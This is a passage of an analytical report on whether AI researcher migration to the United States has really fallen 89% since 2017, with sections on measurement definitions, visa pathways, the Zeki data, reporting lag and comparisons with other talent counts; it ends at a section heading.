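# The fall in AI researchers moving to the United States since 2017, and what it means for AI safety and governance staffing

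## Who is counted as an AI researcher, and how they enter the United States

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are people who build or study AI systems. Those who move to the United States join universities, companies and laboratories there. Many arrive as students and stay to work. According to *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI of its yearly survey of the field, 89% fewer AI scholars were moving to the country than in 2017.

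The claimed fall in migration matters for AI safety and governance because both fields are fairly small and recruit partly from the same graduates. Safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and testing them for dangerous abilities or conduct. Governance staff write, enforce or advise on AI rules, in government and in policy organisations. How short of staff a fall in migration would leave either field depends on who is included in the statistics and which jobs newcomers may legally take.

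### Stock, gross inflow and net flow

The stock is the number of AI workers living in a country at a given time. Gross inflow is the number who move into the country in a given period. Net flow is gross inflow minus the number who leave in the same period. Suppose a country starts with a stock of 100,000:

| | Gross inflow | Departures | Net flow | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 4,000 | +6,000 | 106,000 |
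| Year 2 | 12,000 | 9,000 | +3,000 | 109,000 |

Arrivals rose by a fifth between the two years, but the net flow halved because departures more than doubled. The stock kept growing. A headline saying "migration fell by 50%" would be correct only if it meant the net flow, since arrivals rose. If 12,000 people arrived again in a third year and 11,900 left, the net flow would fall by 97%, to 100, even though arrivals hadn't changed.

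A laboratory that wants to hire someone in Toronto or Bangalore depends on gross inflow, while one trying to keep its foreign staff is concerned with departures. Net flow alone cannot show whether the problem is hiring or retention.

Migration is only one of the things that change the size of the AI workforce. The *AI Talent Report*, by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, lists three: training at American colleges and universities, migration in both directions, and workers switching between AI and other jobs. A country can therefore gain AI workers over a year even if its net migration of them shrinks or turns negative.

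### Who counts as an AI worker

No official statistic defines who counts as an AI researcher. Analysts instead count people with a visible sign of AI work, such as a paper, a skill or a job title.

The narrowest common method counts authors at a leading conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* uses NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Carnegie examined more than 10,000 of those authors. About 34% of the sample worked in the United States, which would mean roughly 8,700 of all the authors did if the sample is representative. Carnegie adopted its method from the think tank MacroPolo. When an author lists several affiliations, MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* uses the one in the author's email address on the paper.

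Carnegie assigns each author a country of origin based on where they took their undergraduate degree, so someone born in Shanghai who went to college in California counts as American in origin. It reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025. This figure appears to compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now, regardless of when they moved, so it would not be a net flow in the sense used above. In a sample of a little over 10,000, 34% work in the United States and 13% took their first degree there, a difference of about 2,100 people, which is close to the reported gain.

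A wider method counts people who have produced something in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses data from Zeki, a company that identifies people from research, data repositories and new models. Stanford HAI calls them AI authors and inventors, and puts 220,520 of them in the United States in 2025, of whom 42% hold a doctorate. The report's appendix gives a total of 658,000 across 21 countries, excluding China. Stanford HAI assigns people to a country by the location in their career history. According to the appendix, the dataset covers people in companies and academic institutions. It is unclear whether it includes the staff of nonprofit safety groups.

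LinkedIn identifies AI talent from what members write about themselves. According to *The AI Workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, members count as "AI engineering talent" if they list at least two AI engineering skills on their profile or have ever held an AI job. In 2024 about 7 in every 1,000 of LinkedIn's more than a billion members qualified, or roughly seven million people. The list of skills includes "model training", but also "AI Strategy" and "Responsible AI", so a policy adviser who listed those last two would count as engineering talent without ever having trained a model.

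The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives LinkedIn's migration figures as net moves per 10,000 LinkedIn members, not as a head count. A small country can therefore rank first, as Luxembourg did in 2025.

Another approach classifies jobs by the work they involve. Luke Koslosky of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) objects that the usual methods mix people who build AI with people who merely use it and people whose work it may change. Counting whole occupations includes programmers who never work with a model, while counting skills includes any job advertisement that mentions AI in passing. CSET now counts "AI development jobs", which contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. The category includes a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator.

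*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) uses this definition to estimate the size of the workforce. Experts labelled 1,023 American job advertisements by hand for whether the role needed technical AI knowledge and whether it contributed directly to building AI systems. Rathinam and Kinoshita used these labels and more than 60 automatic rules to train a classifier, which they applied to advertisements going back to 2010. It classed 94% of advertisements for machine learning engineers as AI development jobs, but only 52% of those for data scientists. They then multiplied the share of AI development advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it, which gave a total of about 519,000 workers in March 2026. CSET's older definition, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million. The new estimate assumes that the jobs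 people hold resemble the jobs employers advertise, which Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge nobody has tested directly for AI roles.

The Council of Economic Advisers counted people by their degrees instead, because it wanted to include everyone who could work in AI, even those now working in other fields. It classed 154 of 2,320 academic fields as relevant to AI software or hardware. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022, against 1,484 in computer science, so counting only degrees with the AI label would have missed most of the people AI companies hire.

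Depending on the definition, the United States has between nine thousand and 28 million AI workers. Losing a thousand people would reduce the total by more than a tenth under the conference count, but by about 0.2% under CSET's new one. None of the definitions fits AI safety or governance very well. A safety researcher who publishes at NeurIPS appears in most of the counts, but one who publishes mainly on a laboratory's website may not appear in the conference count. A lawyer who drafts AI regulation would appear in hardly any count except LinkedIn's, which uses a broad list of skills.

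### The route from student visa to permanent residence

The usual route has four stages: study, work after graduation, a work visa and permanent residence. This order was in place long before the Trump administration began changing fees, selection and vetting in 2025.

The F-1 is the visa for full-time students. A university first admits the applicant and issues a certificate of eligibility. An officer at an American consulate then decides on the visa, and must refuse applicants who can't show that they have enough money for the course and intend to leave the country after it. Applicants in sensitive technical fields may also face a security review that lasts weeks or months. A student with a visa still needs a border officer's permission to enter. This is the most common route into the country for AI researchers. The Council of Economic Advisers found that non-citizens earned 59% of AI-relevant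 doctorates from American universities in 2022, though it wrote "nearly half" in the summary of the same report. They earned 11% of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees.

After graduating, most foreign students who stay use Optional Practical Training (OPT), a work permit attached to the student visa. It lasts 12 months, and graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can apply for 24 more. The university recommends the student, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles immigration applications inside the country, grants or refuses the permit. For the extra 24 months, the employer must sign a training plan and use the government's electronic system for checking work permission, which some very small organisations find awkward. Graduates lose the status if they are unemployed for too long, which in the first year means more than 90 days.

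The next step is the H-1B, an employer-sponsored visa for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. The employer files a wage declaration with the Department of Labor and registers the worker with USCIS. Congress has capped new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year, including 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. When registrations exceed the cap, USCIS holds a lottery, so even a well-qualified person with a willing employer can miss out. Those selected still need USCIS to approve the full petition, and those living abroad also need a consulate to issue the visa. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so their postdoctoral researchers can skip the lottery. The visa normally lasts up to six years.

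The O-1A is for people of "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics, and has no yearly cap or lottery. An employer or agent files the petition, and USCIS decides whether the person has won a major international prize or meets at least three of eight criteria. These include scholarly articles, original contributions of major significance, a high salary and judging others' work. Reviewing conference papers can help meet the last of these. The drawback is that approval depends on an officer's judgement of the evidence, which tends to favour people with a long record over recent doctoral graduates.

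Permanent residence, the "green card", frees the holder from dependence on one employer. In the common employer-sponsored route, the Department of Labor must first certify that no qualified American worker is available. USCIS then decides on the employer's petition, and the worker waits for one of a limited number of green cards. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of them, so those born in India and China can wait many years after their petitions are approved. USCIS, or a consulate for those abroad, makes the final decision. Researchers with strong records can petition for themselves, without an employer or the labour-market test, if they show extraordinary ability or that their work serves the national interest.

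Some researchers take a different route. Visiting scholars often come on the J-1 exchange visa, which requires some of them to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. Multinational companies can use the L-1 visa to transfer staff from offices abroad.

How often AI researchers have trouble with immigration is harder to establish. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that 60% of non-citizen AI PhDs in the United States described immigration difficulties, compared with 12% of their counterparts in other countries. Over half of those who had left said immigration issues were relevant to their decision, though some would presumably have left anyway, for a better job or to be near family.

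Entry routes also match poorly with the definitions used to count AI researchers. A 22-year-old who arrives on an F-1 student visa with no publications, AI job or listed AI skills is not yet an AI worker under any of the work-based definitions. Some counts may include her move later, based on the history in her career profile, but others will only include her as someone already working in the United States.

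### The two talent pipelines

A talent pipeline is the sequence of study, training programme, first job and senior post through which a field gets its staff. In safety research it usually begins with a degree in computer science, mathematics or physics, often a doctorate. Many people then spend some months in a training programme. MATS, which started in Berkeley, pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, and AI companies such as Anthropic run their own fellowships. The main employers are the safety teams of the large AI developers, university groups, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, which test models or study how to control them. Governments also hire for similar work. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, evaluates advanced models.

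A foreign researcher's visa options depend heavily on the type of employer. A company can pay lawyers and file several kinds of petition at once, but its H-1B candidates must go through the lottery. Universities are exempt from the lottery, and nonprofits may be too if research is a fundamental part of their work. A three-person organisation may lack both the money and the experience to sponsor anyone.

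Governance staff are a more mixed group of lawyers, economists, political scientists, and engineers who have moved into policy. They work in federal agencies, congressional offices and state governments, in think tanks such as CSET and RAND, and in the policy departments of AI companies. People often enter through internships or through fellowships that place them in government for a year or two. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship for emerging technology, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a much older one for scientists, which is open only to US citizens.

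Citizenship is the main difference between the routes into AI safety research and AI governance. Think tanks and companies can hire policy analysts from abroad on the same visas as engineers, but federal agencies, with few exceptions, appoint only citizens, and jobs that need a security clearance are almost entirely closed to noncitizens. A green card holder must normally wait five years before applying for citizenship. A student who arrives today for a doctorate, works on OPT and an H-1B, and then waits for permanent residence is therefore unlikely to be eligible for most federal AI jobs for well over a decade, though she could be doing safety research at a university within months.

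## How the 89% figure was produced and what it measures

The 89% figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (April 2026), the first chapter of the AI Index. The chapter also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% "in the last year alone". It doesn't give the number of people behind either percentage. Its only migration data are in a set of country charts at the end, which plot net flow.

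### The headline and the chart

In the charts, US net flow peaks at 324.6 in 2022 and falls to 26.0 by 2025. But the headline is about people "moving to" the country, which ordinarily means gross inflow.

Stanford HAI never states which series produced the 89%. The appendix to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* says the mobility data track "inflows and outflows", so the percentage could have been calculated from arrivals alone, but the report contains no figures for arrivals. The web version of the chapter and Stanford HAI's news summary both place the claim beside the net flow charts, so the 89% is very probably based on net flow. Stanford HAI offers the data behind its charts in a public Google Drive folder, and the yearly values there would show which series was used. The figures for 2017 and 2024 below are inferred from the published percentages.

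Discussion of the figure soon blurred the distinction between net inflow and the number of people moving to the United States. Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026) is the transcript of an event held two days after the news summary came out. Sha Sajadieh, the lead author of the AI Index, repeated there that the number of people moving to the country had dropped by 89%, and a moderator called it "the immigration drop". When another moderator asked about the chart, Ray Perrault, who co-chairs the Index, replied that the country was hurting itself by turning down brilliant people from abroad. A commentary from Fudan University correctly described the figure as a fall in net inflow, but measured it "from the 2017 peak", although the peak was in 2022.

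"Immigration" is also imprecise here, because the data track where people work, regardless of nationality. An American who comes home from a job in London counts as an arrival, as does an Indian engineer on her first work visa.

### How Zeki finds people and counts their moves

The data come from Zeki, a British company founded by Tom Hurd, who previously led the British government's counter-terrorism and homeland security work and set up its Joint Biosecurity Centre during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bordoloi (2025) reports that Zeki draws on more than 30,000 sources, including publications, patents and competition results, and uses AI to match records for the same person. It sells the results to technology companies for recruitment, and to investors and governments. Zeki built the database to find people worth hiring, and the migration figures are a by-product.

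The appendix describes the method only in outline. The steps appear to be these:

1. Zeki identifies AI authors and inventors from their published work, 658,000 of them for the 2026 edition.
2. It assembles a career history for each person from the open web and from data it buys.
3. A move from a job in one country to a job in another counts as a departure from the first and an arrival in the second.
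4. Zeki smooths the resulting net flow with a 12-month moving average.

Because this method relies entirely on public information, it can miss people with little online presence. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives the same caution about a later Zeki analysis, which followed 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies.

Most of the 21 countries in the data are rich, but the data also include India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Stanford HAI's published national stocks for these 21 countries add up to about 523,000 people, about 135,000 fewer than the stated total. The rest may live in other countries or have no known location, but the appendix doesn't explain the difference.

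A more serious gap is that the data probably count very few moves between the 21 countries and the rest of the world. A move from one of the 21 countries to another adds one departure and one arrival, so it cancels out in the group's total, leaving only the group's net gain from the rest of the world. For 2025, the 21 published flows add up to a gain of four people. If the data fully covered moves into and out of the group, arrivals and departures would have been almost equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If those moves are missing, a researcher who goes from Beijing, Tehran or Hanoi to California doesn't appear as an arrival. China is the most important omission, since its graduates have long been one of the largest foreign groups in American doctoral programmes in computing.

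Students may be missing too, because Zeki keeps education in a separate timeline from the career history. If someone finishes a first degree in Mumbai, goes straight to a doctorate in California and then joins a company there, her first job is in the United States, so her career history may contain no change of country. Such cases are common, but the appendix doesn't cover them.

Zeki's own figures suggest that its net flow series leaves out a lot. Quinn's *Is America Losing Its Edge In the Global Race for AI Talent?* reports, from Zeki's previous edition, that 322,000 top AI professionals worked in the United States and that 40% of them, or about 129,000, originally came from other countries. The net flow series shows a gain of fewer than 4,000 people even in its best year, and sixteen years at that rate, from 2010 to 2025, would add about 62,000. Some of the rest will have arrived before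 2010, when the data begin, but probably not all.

### From monthly averages to people

The chapter's figure of 26.0 for the United States means a net gain of 26 people a month, or 312 over the year. The chart's axis is labeled "12-month rolling avg.", and the decimals fit an average of monthly counts, since every 2025 value is a whole number of twelfths. For example, the United Kingdom's 5.17 is 62 divided by 12, Canada's −7.08 is −85 divided by 12, and India's −16.92 is −203 divided by 12.

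The missing values for 2017 and 2024 can be calculated from the two percentages. If 26.0 a month is 89% below the 2017 value, the 2017 value was 26.0 ÷ 0.11, or about 236 a month. If it is 80% below the 2024 value, the 2024 value was 26.0 ÷ 0.20, or 130 a month.

| Year | Net flow per month | Net flow per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 236 | about 2,800 | inferred from the 89% fall |
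| 2022 | 324.6 | about 3,900 | published |
| 2024 | about 130 | about 1,560 | inferred from the 80% fall |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 | published |

Because the percentages are rounded, the 2017 value could be anywhere from 226 to 248, and the 2024 value from 127 to 133.

The series was about 37% higher in 2022 than in 2017, then fell 60% over the next two years and another 80% in the third. Measured from the 2022 peak, the fall would be 92%. "Since 2017" is true as a comparison of two years, but it suggests a long decline, when the fall took three years at most. Stanford HAI doesn't explain why it chose 2017, though the first AI Index appeared that year.

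Two other statements don't fit this reconstruction. The chapter describes the United States as "net positive since 2020", which would be odd if the flow had also been positive in 2017. The date is probably a slip for 2010, because the American chart begins in 2010 and its axis starts at zero, while the axes for all the other countries leave room for negative values. According to Brookings, Sajadieh said at the event that 80% "of that decline" came in the last year. That would mean the flow was about 194 a month in 2024 and fell by about 87% in 2025. The report's main takeaways, the chapter and the news summary all give an 80% fall in one year instead, so that version is safer to use.

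These numbers are small relative to the workforce. A net gain of 312 people is 0.14% of the 220,520 AI authors and inventors Zeki counts in the United States. The annual net gain fell by about 2,500 people between 2017 and 2025, which is a little over 1% of that workforce. The drop could still matter if it continued for a decade, or if the missing people were unusually good.

The United States also still gained more people than any other country in the data, followed by the United Kingdom with 62. Zeki Data's 2025 press release *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* had predicted that the United States would stop being the destination of choice in 2025 and that India would become "a consumer, not a provider" of top AI talent. In Zeki's later figures for 2025, the United States still ranked first and India last.

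The net flow is so small that a modest error, such as missing a hundred arrivals, would change the 2025 figure by about a third.

### Reporting lag and the carry-forward rule

Zeki counts moves from career profiles, and reporting lag is the delay between a person's move and its appearance in their profile. According to the appendix, people are often slow to update their profiles, especially after layoffs and career breaks. If a person's latest job has no end date, or the profile has not changed for some time, Zeki treats the person as still living in their last known location, a rule it calls Last Known Residency.

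If an engineer moves from Bangalore to Seattle in March 2025 but doesn't update his profile until the following spring, the profile still lists the Bangalore job with no end date at the end of 2025. Under Zeki's rule, he counts as being in India for the whole year, so the data show neither a departure from India nor an arrival in the United States. Once he updates the profile, the next edition can date his move to March 2025, changing the published figure for that year.

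The rule makes sense for counting how many AI workers are in a country, because most people who haven't updated a profile are still where they were. It causes a problem when counting how many move in or out. Suppose that in every month from 2022 to 2025, 400 AI workers move to the United States and 200 leave, so the true net flow is always 200 a month. Suppose also that Zeki collects its data at the end of 2025, when everyone who moved in 2022 has updated their profile but most of those who moved in 2025 haven't.

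| Year of move | Share of moves visible | Measured arrivals per month | Measured departures per month | Measured net flow per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100% | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 2023 | 90% | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| 2024 | 70% | 280 | 140 | 140 |
| 2025 | 30% | 120 | 60 | 60 |

Measured net flow falls by 70% in three years, and fastest at the end, even though actual migration never changed. The 12-month moving average doesn't correct this, because it smooths month-to-month jumps but can't add moves that nobody has recorded yet.

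Slow updating alone could explain the reported drop in net flow from 130 to 26 only if the share of moves visible for 2025 were one fifth of the share visible for 2024. If Zeki could see 90% of the 2024 moves, for instance, it would have to see only 18% of the 2025 ones. This can't be ruled out, because neither Zeki nor Stanford HAI has published how long updates take, but it would be a very long delay for a whole profession.

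A delay that affects arrivals more than departures can more easily produce a large error. People enter Zeki's data only once they have contributed to a paper, a dataset or a model. Somebody who moved in 2017 has had eight years to do so, while somebody who moved in 2025 has had a few months. People who leave the United States have often worked there for some time and are more likely to be in the database already, so recent arrivals would be harder to detect than recent departures. In the invented example, if Zeki recorded 90% of departures in 2025 but only 55% of arrivals, it would count 180 people leaving and 220 arriving. The net flow would appear to be 40 instead of 200, a fall of 80%, even though migration had not changed.

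Secrecy at AI companies could lengthen this delay. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers. New staff who can't publish take longer to show up in a database built on published work.

Lag can also make the measured net flow too high. A researcher who joins a well-known laboratory in San Francisco may announce it within days, while one who loses a job there and goes home may leave the old job listed as current for months. Zeki would then count her as still living in the United States. This may have happened in 2025, since layoffs are the case the appendix warns about. The most recent figure in the series is therefore the least reliable. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because the flow was positive and new arrivals take time to enter the database, but Zeki's published description isn't enough to confirm this.

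### India's shrinking outflow

India had the largest net outflow of the 21 countries in 2025, at 203 people, which ThePrint reported under the heading "The brain drain". But India's outflow had become much smaller than it once was. The axis on India's chart runs down to −350 a month, while the axes for most other countries stop at −40, so India was presumably once losing hundreds of people every month. The chart description in the web version of the chapter also says that India's sharply negative flow recovers near the end.

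One reading is that Indian researchers really began to stay at home. Quinn reports that newly trained specialists were increasingly choosing to work or study in India, although 44% of the country's top AI talent lived abroad and more than 10,000 had moved to the United States in five years. The Indian government opened six more of its Institutes of Technology in 2015 and has been supporting AI start-ups through its AI Mission programme. Semafor's *Reports* (2025) adds that emigration to the United States had become more difficult. If so, the fall in the American figure is also real, and India accounts for much of it.

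The other reading is that delays in updating profiles pulled both countries' net flows towards zero. If an engineer moves from Bangalore to Seattle without updating his profile, India's recorded net outflow and America's recorded net inflow are each one person too small.

India's figures can't confirm the American ones, because both count many of the same moves. The net flows of the 21 countries add up to almost zero, so a large American gain has to appear as losses elsewhere in the group, and India's loss was by far the largest. Quinn and Semafor also took their accounts of India at least partly from Zeki. Admissions and visa records would be better evidence, because they don't depend on people updating their profiles.

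Canada's figures give some reason to think that lag alone doesn't explain the fall. Canada had a strong net inflow around 2020 and a net loss of 85 people in 2025. If lag hid the same share of arrivals and departures, it could shrink a positive flow but never turn it negative. Either Canada really began to lose people or the data were missing a larger share of its arrivals than of its departures, but the numbers are too small to tell which.

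### The same year in two editions

If lag matters, the figure for a given year should change as people update their profiles. A rough test is possible because Zeki published an earlier set of figures on 30 April 2025, a year before the AI Index.

That edition included a 12-month rolling average of American net flow. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) describes a decline that began in late 2022 and had reached the "break even" point, with as many people leaving as arriving. The AI Index of 2026 implies that about 130 more people a month arrived than left in 2024. At first sight, a year of profile updates changed the estimate from roughly zero to a net gain of about 1,560 people.

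The dates do not match exactly. The latest point in the earlier chart may cover the twelve months ending in early 2025 rather than calendar 2024. Because the chart was published in April 2025, though, at least eight of those months must fall in 2024. For both editions to be right, net flow would have had to be very high in the first months of 2024, fall to zero or below by early 2025, and then recover enough to leave 2025 with a surplus of 312. That is possible, but it would be strange, and nobody has reported such a pattern.

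The change in the sample is a bigger problem:

| | Zeki's 2025 edition | AI Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | about 800,000 | 658,000 |
| Countries | 115, without China | 21, without China |
| People in the United States | 322,000 | 220,520 |
| American net flow around 2024 | about zero | about 130 a month (inferred) |

Zeki counted about 100,000 fewer people in the United States in the later edition. That many people did not leave, so Zeki must have changed whom it counts. It had done so before. According to HRTech Cube, the 2024 edition covered only 140,000 people. The choice of countries could also matter. If the United States was losing people to countries that are on the list of 115 but not on the list of 21, the earlier edition would show a lower net flow even with perfect data. That loss would have to be about 1,560 people a year to explain the whole gap.

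The comparison is therefore suggestive at best. Both editions show a decline that starts after 2022 and nears zero at the end of the data, which is a year later in the second edition. Lag would produce this pattern, because the newest figures would always look worst and then improve, but so could a real decline measured on two different samples.

The possible error is large enough to matter. If the 2025 figure eventually rose by 130, as the 2024 figure seems to have done, it would reach 156 a month. That would be about a third below 2017 instead of 89% below, and higher than the present figure for 2024. There is no particular reason to expect a revision of exactly that size, and the 2024 figure could also rise again.

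Zeki could largely settle the question by counting 2025 again with the same people, countries and definitions, and publishing both sets of figures. The next AI Index will do so only if the sample stays the same. Until then, the evidence for a fall after 2022 is stronger than the evidence for its size, and the 2025 figure is best treated as provisional. Counts that don't rely on Zeki's profiles, such as those by Carnegie and LinkedIn, are a better check on the 2025 figure than Zeki's figures for other countries.

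## What other counts of AI migration show

Several other groups have used conference papers, online profiles and doctoral theses to count AI workers. Some counts show where people work on a given date, others track moves, and very few separate arrivals from departures. Each count can therefore test only part of the claim that migration to the United States has fallen by 89%.

### Authors at the NeurIPS conference

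The longest-running count covers authors at NeurIPS. MacroPolo counted them in 2019 and 2022. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's China centre repeated the count for that year's conference and published the results in September 2026. It used AI tools to trace its sample of more than 10,000 authors, whereas MacroPolo had traced 867 in 2022. Authors are counted in the country of their current university or employer, so the count includes doctoral students, whom Zeki's career histories may miss.

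The share of authors working in the United States fell from 46% in 2022 to 34% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27% to 41%. The rest of the world's share fell from 27% to 25%, so the share that the United States lost went almost entirely to China.

Of the authors in the 2025 sample, 57% earned their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. China's retention rate, meaning the share of authors with Chinese first degrees who now work in China, rose from 57% to 69% in three years. The retention rate was 89% for the United States, 77% for South Korea and 60% for Europe.

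MacroPolo reported a margin of error of 7 points for its 2022 percentages, and a larger one for subgroups. Sampling error alone can't explain the changes of 12 and 14 points in where authors work. The rise in China's retention rate is less certain, because the 2022 figure comes from only about 400 people.

The American share was already falling before 2022. *Global AI talent flows* (2021), which reproduces the findings of MacroPolo's first tracker, puts it at nearly 60% in 2019. It also reports that 29% of authors that year had first degrees from Chinese universities. By 2022 the share with Chinese degrees had risen to 47%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The share of top researchers working outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points over the same period, to 42%. Nearly all the Indian authors worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked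 in India.

The United States' share thus fell about as much between 2019 and 2022 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Yet Zeki's net flow peaked in 2022. A country's share can fall while it is gaining more people from abroad than before, so the drop to 34% does not confirm the drop in migration.

### The American head count

The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States rose while their share fell, because the conference grew so fast. The totals for 2019 and 2022 in the table below are estimates based on the number of authors per paper in MacroPolo's sample and the number of papers accepted. In 2022, the sample had 867 authors on 186 papers, or about 4.7 per paper, and the conference accepted 2,671 papers.

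| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors | about 5,500 | about 12,450 | 25,677 |
| Share working in the United States | nearly 60% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in the United States | about 3,300 | about 5,700 | about 8,700 |

The American head count grew by about half between 2022 and 2025, while China's roughly tripled, from about 3,400 to 10,500. The 2022 estimate is probably too high because it counts people with two papers twice, so the American increase was probably even larger. For the American number to have fallen, the 2022 conference would have to have had about 19,000 authors, or seven per paper.

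Researchers with foreign first degrees account for most of the increase. Americans and Chinese together made up 75% of the authors working in the United States in 2022, and 38% had Chinese degrees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. So 37% had American first degrees, and the other 63%, about 3,600 people, had foreign ones. The same calculation for 2025, using the American retention rate of 89%, gives about 5,800 people with foreign first degrees.

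The number of emigrants can rise even as the rate of emigration falls, as happened among authors with Chinese first degrees. The share of them working in the United States fell from about 37% to 25%, but their number there rose from about 2,200 to 3,700 because the whole group grew so much.

These increases are weak evidence of how many people arrived in 2025. Somebody who came for a doctorate in 2019 and first published at NeurIPS in 2025 would be newly counted six years after arriving. A sharp fall in arrivals last year would take several years to affect the number of authors.

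### Why Carnegie's net gain is not a yearly flow

Carnegie reports a net gain of 2,145 authors for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Both figures appear to compare where authors took their first degree with where they work now. In the sample, 57% had studied in China and 41% worked there, a gap of 16 points, or about 1,640 people. Rounding can explain why this is less than 1,729.

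The American gain in 2025 includes moves made in earlier years, so it is not comparable with Zeki's net flow of 312, which is supposed to cover moves in a single year. A researcher who left Beijing for Stanford in 2004 adds one to the gain in 2025, and would have added one in 2019 and 2022 as well. An Indian who took her first degree at Berkeley and then went home counts as an American loss. The figure would have been much the same if nobody had crossed a border in 2025. It also covers only the 40% of authors in the sample, and would be about 5,400 for the whole conference.

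Another of Carnegie's comparisons depends on very few people. It reports 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The 2022 sample included about 150 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to 1 would mean that it included only three American-origin researchers in China. One or two more would have removed the apparent change.

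The main weakness of the series is that it counts only people who publish at one conference. Google was the leading institution in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. If American companies now keep more of their research secret, the American share would fall even if nobody moved. The growth in Chinese research is harder to doubt, since other data also suggest it. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports, using figures cited by The Economist, that half the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019.

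### LinkedIn's net migration rate

LinkedIn's measure is the closest to Zeki's because both track yearly net flow. The OECD's methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, explains that a member who changes the location on their profile from Paris to London counts as having migrated. The rates below are net moves per 10,000 members.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the American rate at 1.07 in 2024. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's latest report gives two rates for 2025, 1.22 in one chart and 0.92 in the next, although both charts cite LinkedIn. The charts also differ for other countries. Germany's rate, for example, is 0.17 in the first and 1.09 in the second. In the previous edition, the two charts matched.

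Net migration to the United States therefore either rose or fell by 14% in 2025. Neither result is close to the 80% fall in Zeki's data for the same year, which would have taken LinkedIn's rate from 1.07 to about 0.2.

LinkedIn also counts far more people than Zeki does. If it has 200 million American members, a rate of 1 per 10,000 is a net gain of 20,000 a year, more than sixty times Zeki's figure for 2025. Most of these people are probably engineers and data scientists who have never published anything. A collapse in migration among a few thousand leading researchers might not be visible in a total that large.

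Reporting lag should lower the newest year's count less in LinkedIn's data than in Zeki's. LinkedIn appears to count a move when the member updates their location, whereas Zeki dates moves by the career history. Somebody who moved in late 2024 and updated their profile in 2025 would therefore count in LinkedIn's 2025 figure. Such late updates make up for some of the current year's moves that members have not yet reported, but they also mean that a real fall would show up late.

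Rates from earlier years are of little use for measuring a trend. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 0.40 for 2023, which would mean net migration more than doubled the next year. But between those two editions, the measured share of Israel's LinkedIn members who work in AI rose from 1.1% to 2.0%. A country's AI workforce can't grow that fast, so LinkedIn must have changed whom it counts. In its note, the OECD also warns of a break in the data in 2019.

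More members also list AI skills now. Stanford HAI reports that the share of members who count as AI workers grew by at least 75% in every country between 2019 and 2025. An engineer who moves to Seattle today is more likely to count as an AI worker than one with the same job who moved there in 2019. The migration rate could therefore stay steady even if AI workers moved less often.

LinkedIn data can also be used to check India's shrinking outflow in Zeki's data, which could have been real or a result of late updates. In the second of the two charts, India's net loss fell from 1.55 per 10,000 members in 2024 to 1.28 in 2025. This suggests a modest fall in emigration, but LinkedIn covers less than 40% of India's workforce, and any small change is doubtful because the charts disagree.

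### Arrivals from the rest of the world

Hardly anyone publishes figures for gross inflow. *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, comes closest. BCG tracks more than 220 million people with at least a bachelor's degree, and classes those who list one of about 14 technical skills, such as computer vision or data science, as AI talent. About 315,000 people in this AI group moved between countries in 2025, 12% fewer than in 2024. Moves by people with doctorates in any subject fell by 19%.

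The United States increased its share of the world's migrants among highly skilled workers overall, scientists and engineers, and people with doctorates. AI talent was the only group in which its share did not rise, and BCG writes in an article on the same data that the country "ceded ground". If the number of AI workers migrating worldwide fell by 12% and the American share did not rise, the number arriving in the United States must have fallen by at least 12%.

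This is the best available estimate of the fall in arrivals, but it has weaknesses. BCG collected its data on the last day of 2025, so if it took moves from online profiles, as some of its earlier work did, it will have missed people who had not yet updated theirs. BCG also changed its method between editions. *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) puts the fall in all highly skilled migration at 8.5%, using the older method and data to the end of August. The later edition puts it at 11.6% for the full year.

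BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) also supports Zeki on when the decline began. It found that flows of technology workers into the United States had been declining for more than two years before the 2025 policy changes.

### Moves between the United States and Europe

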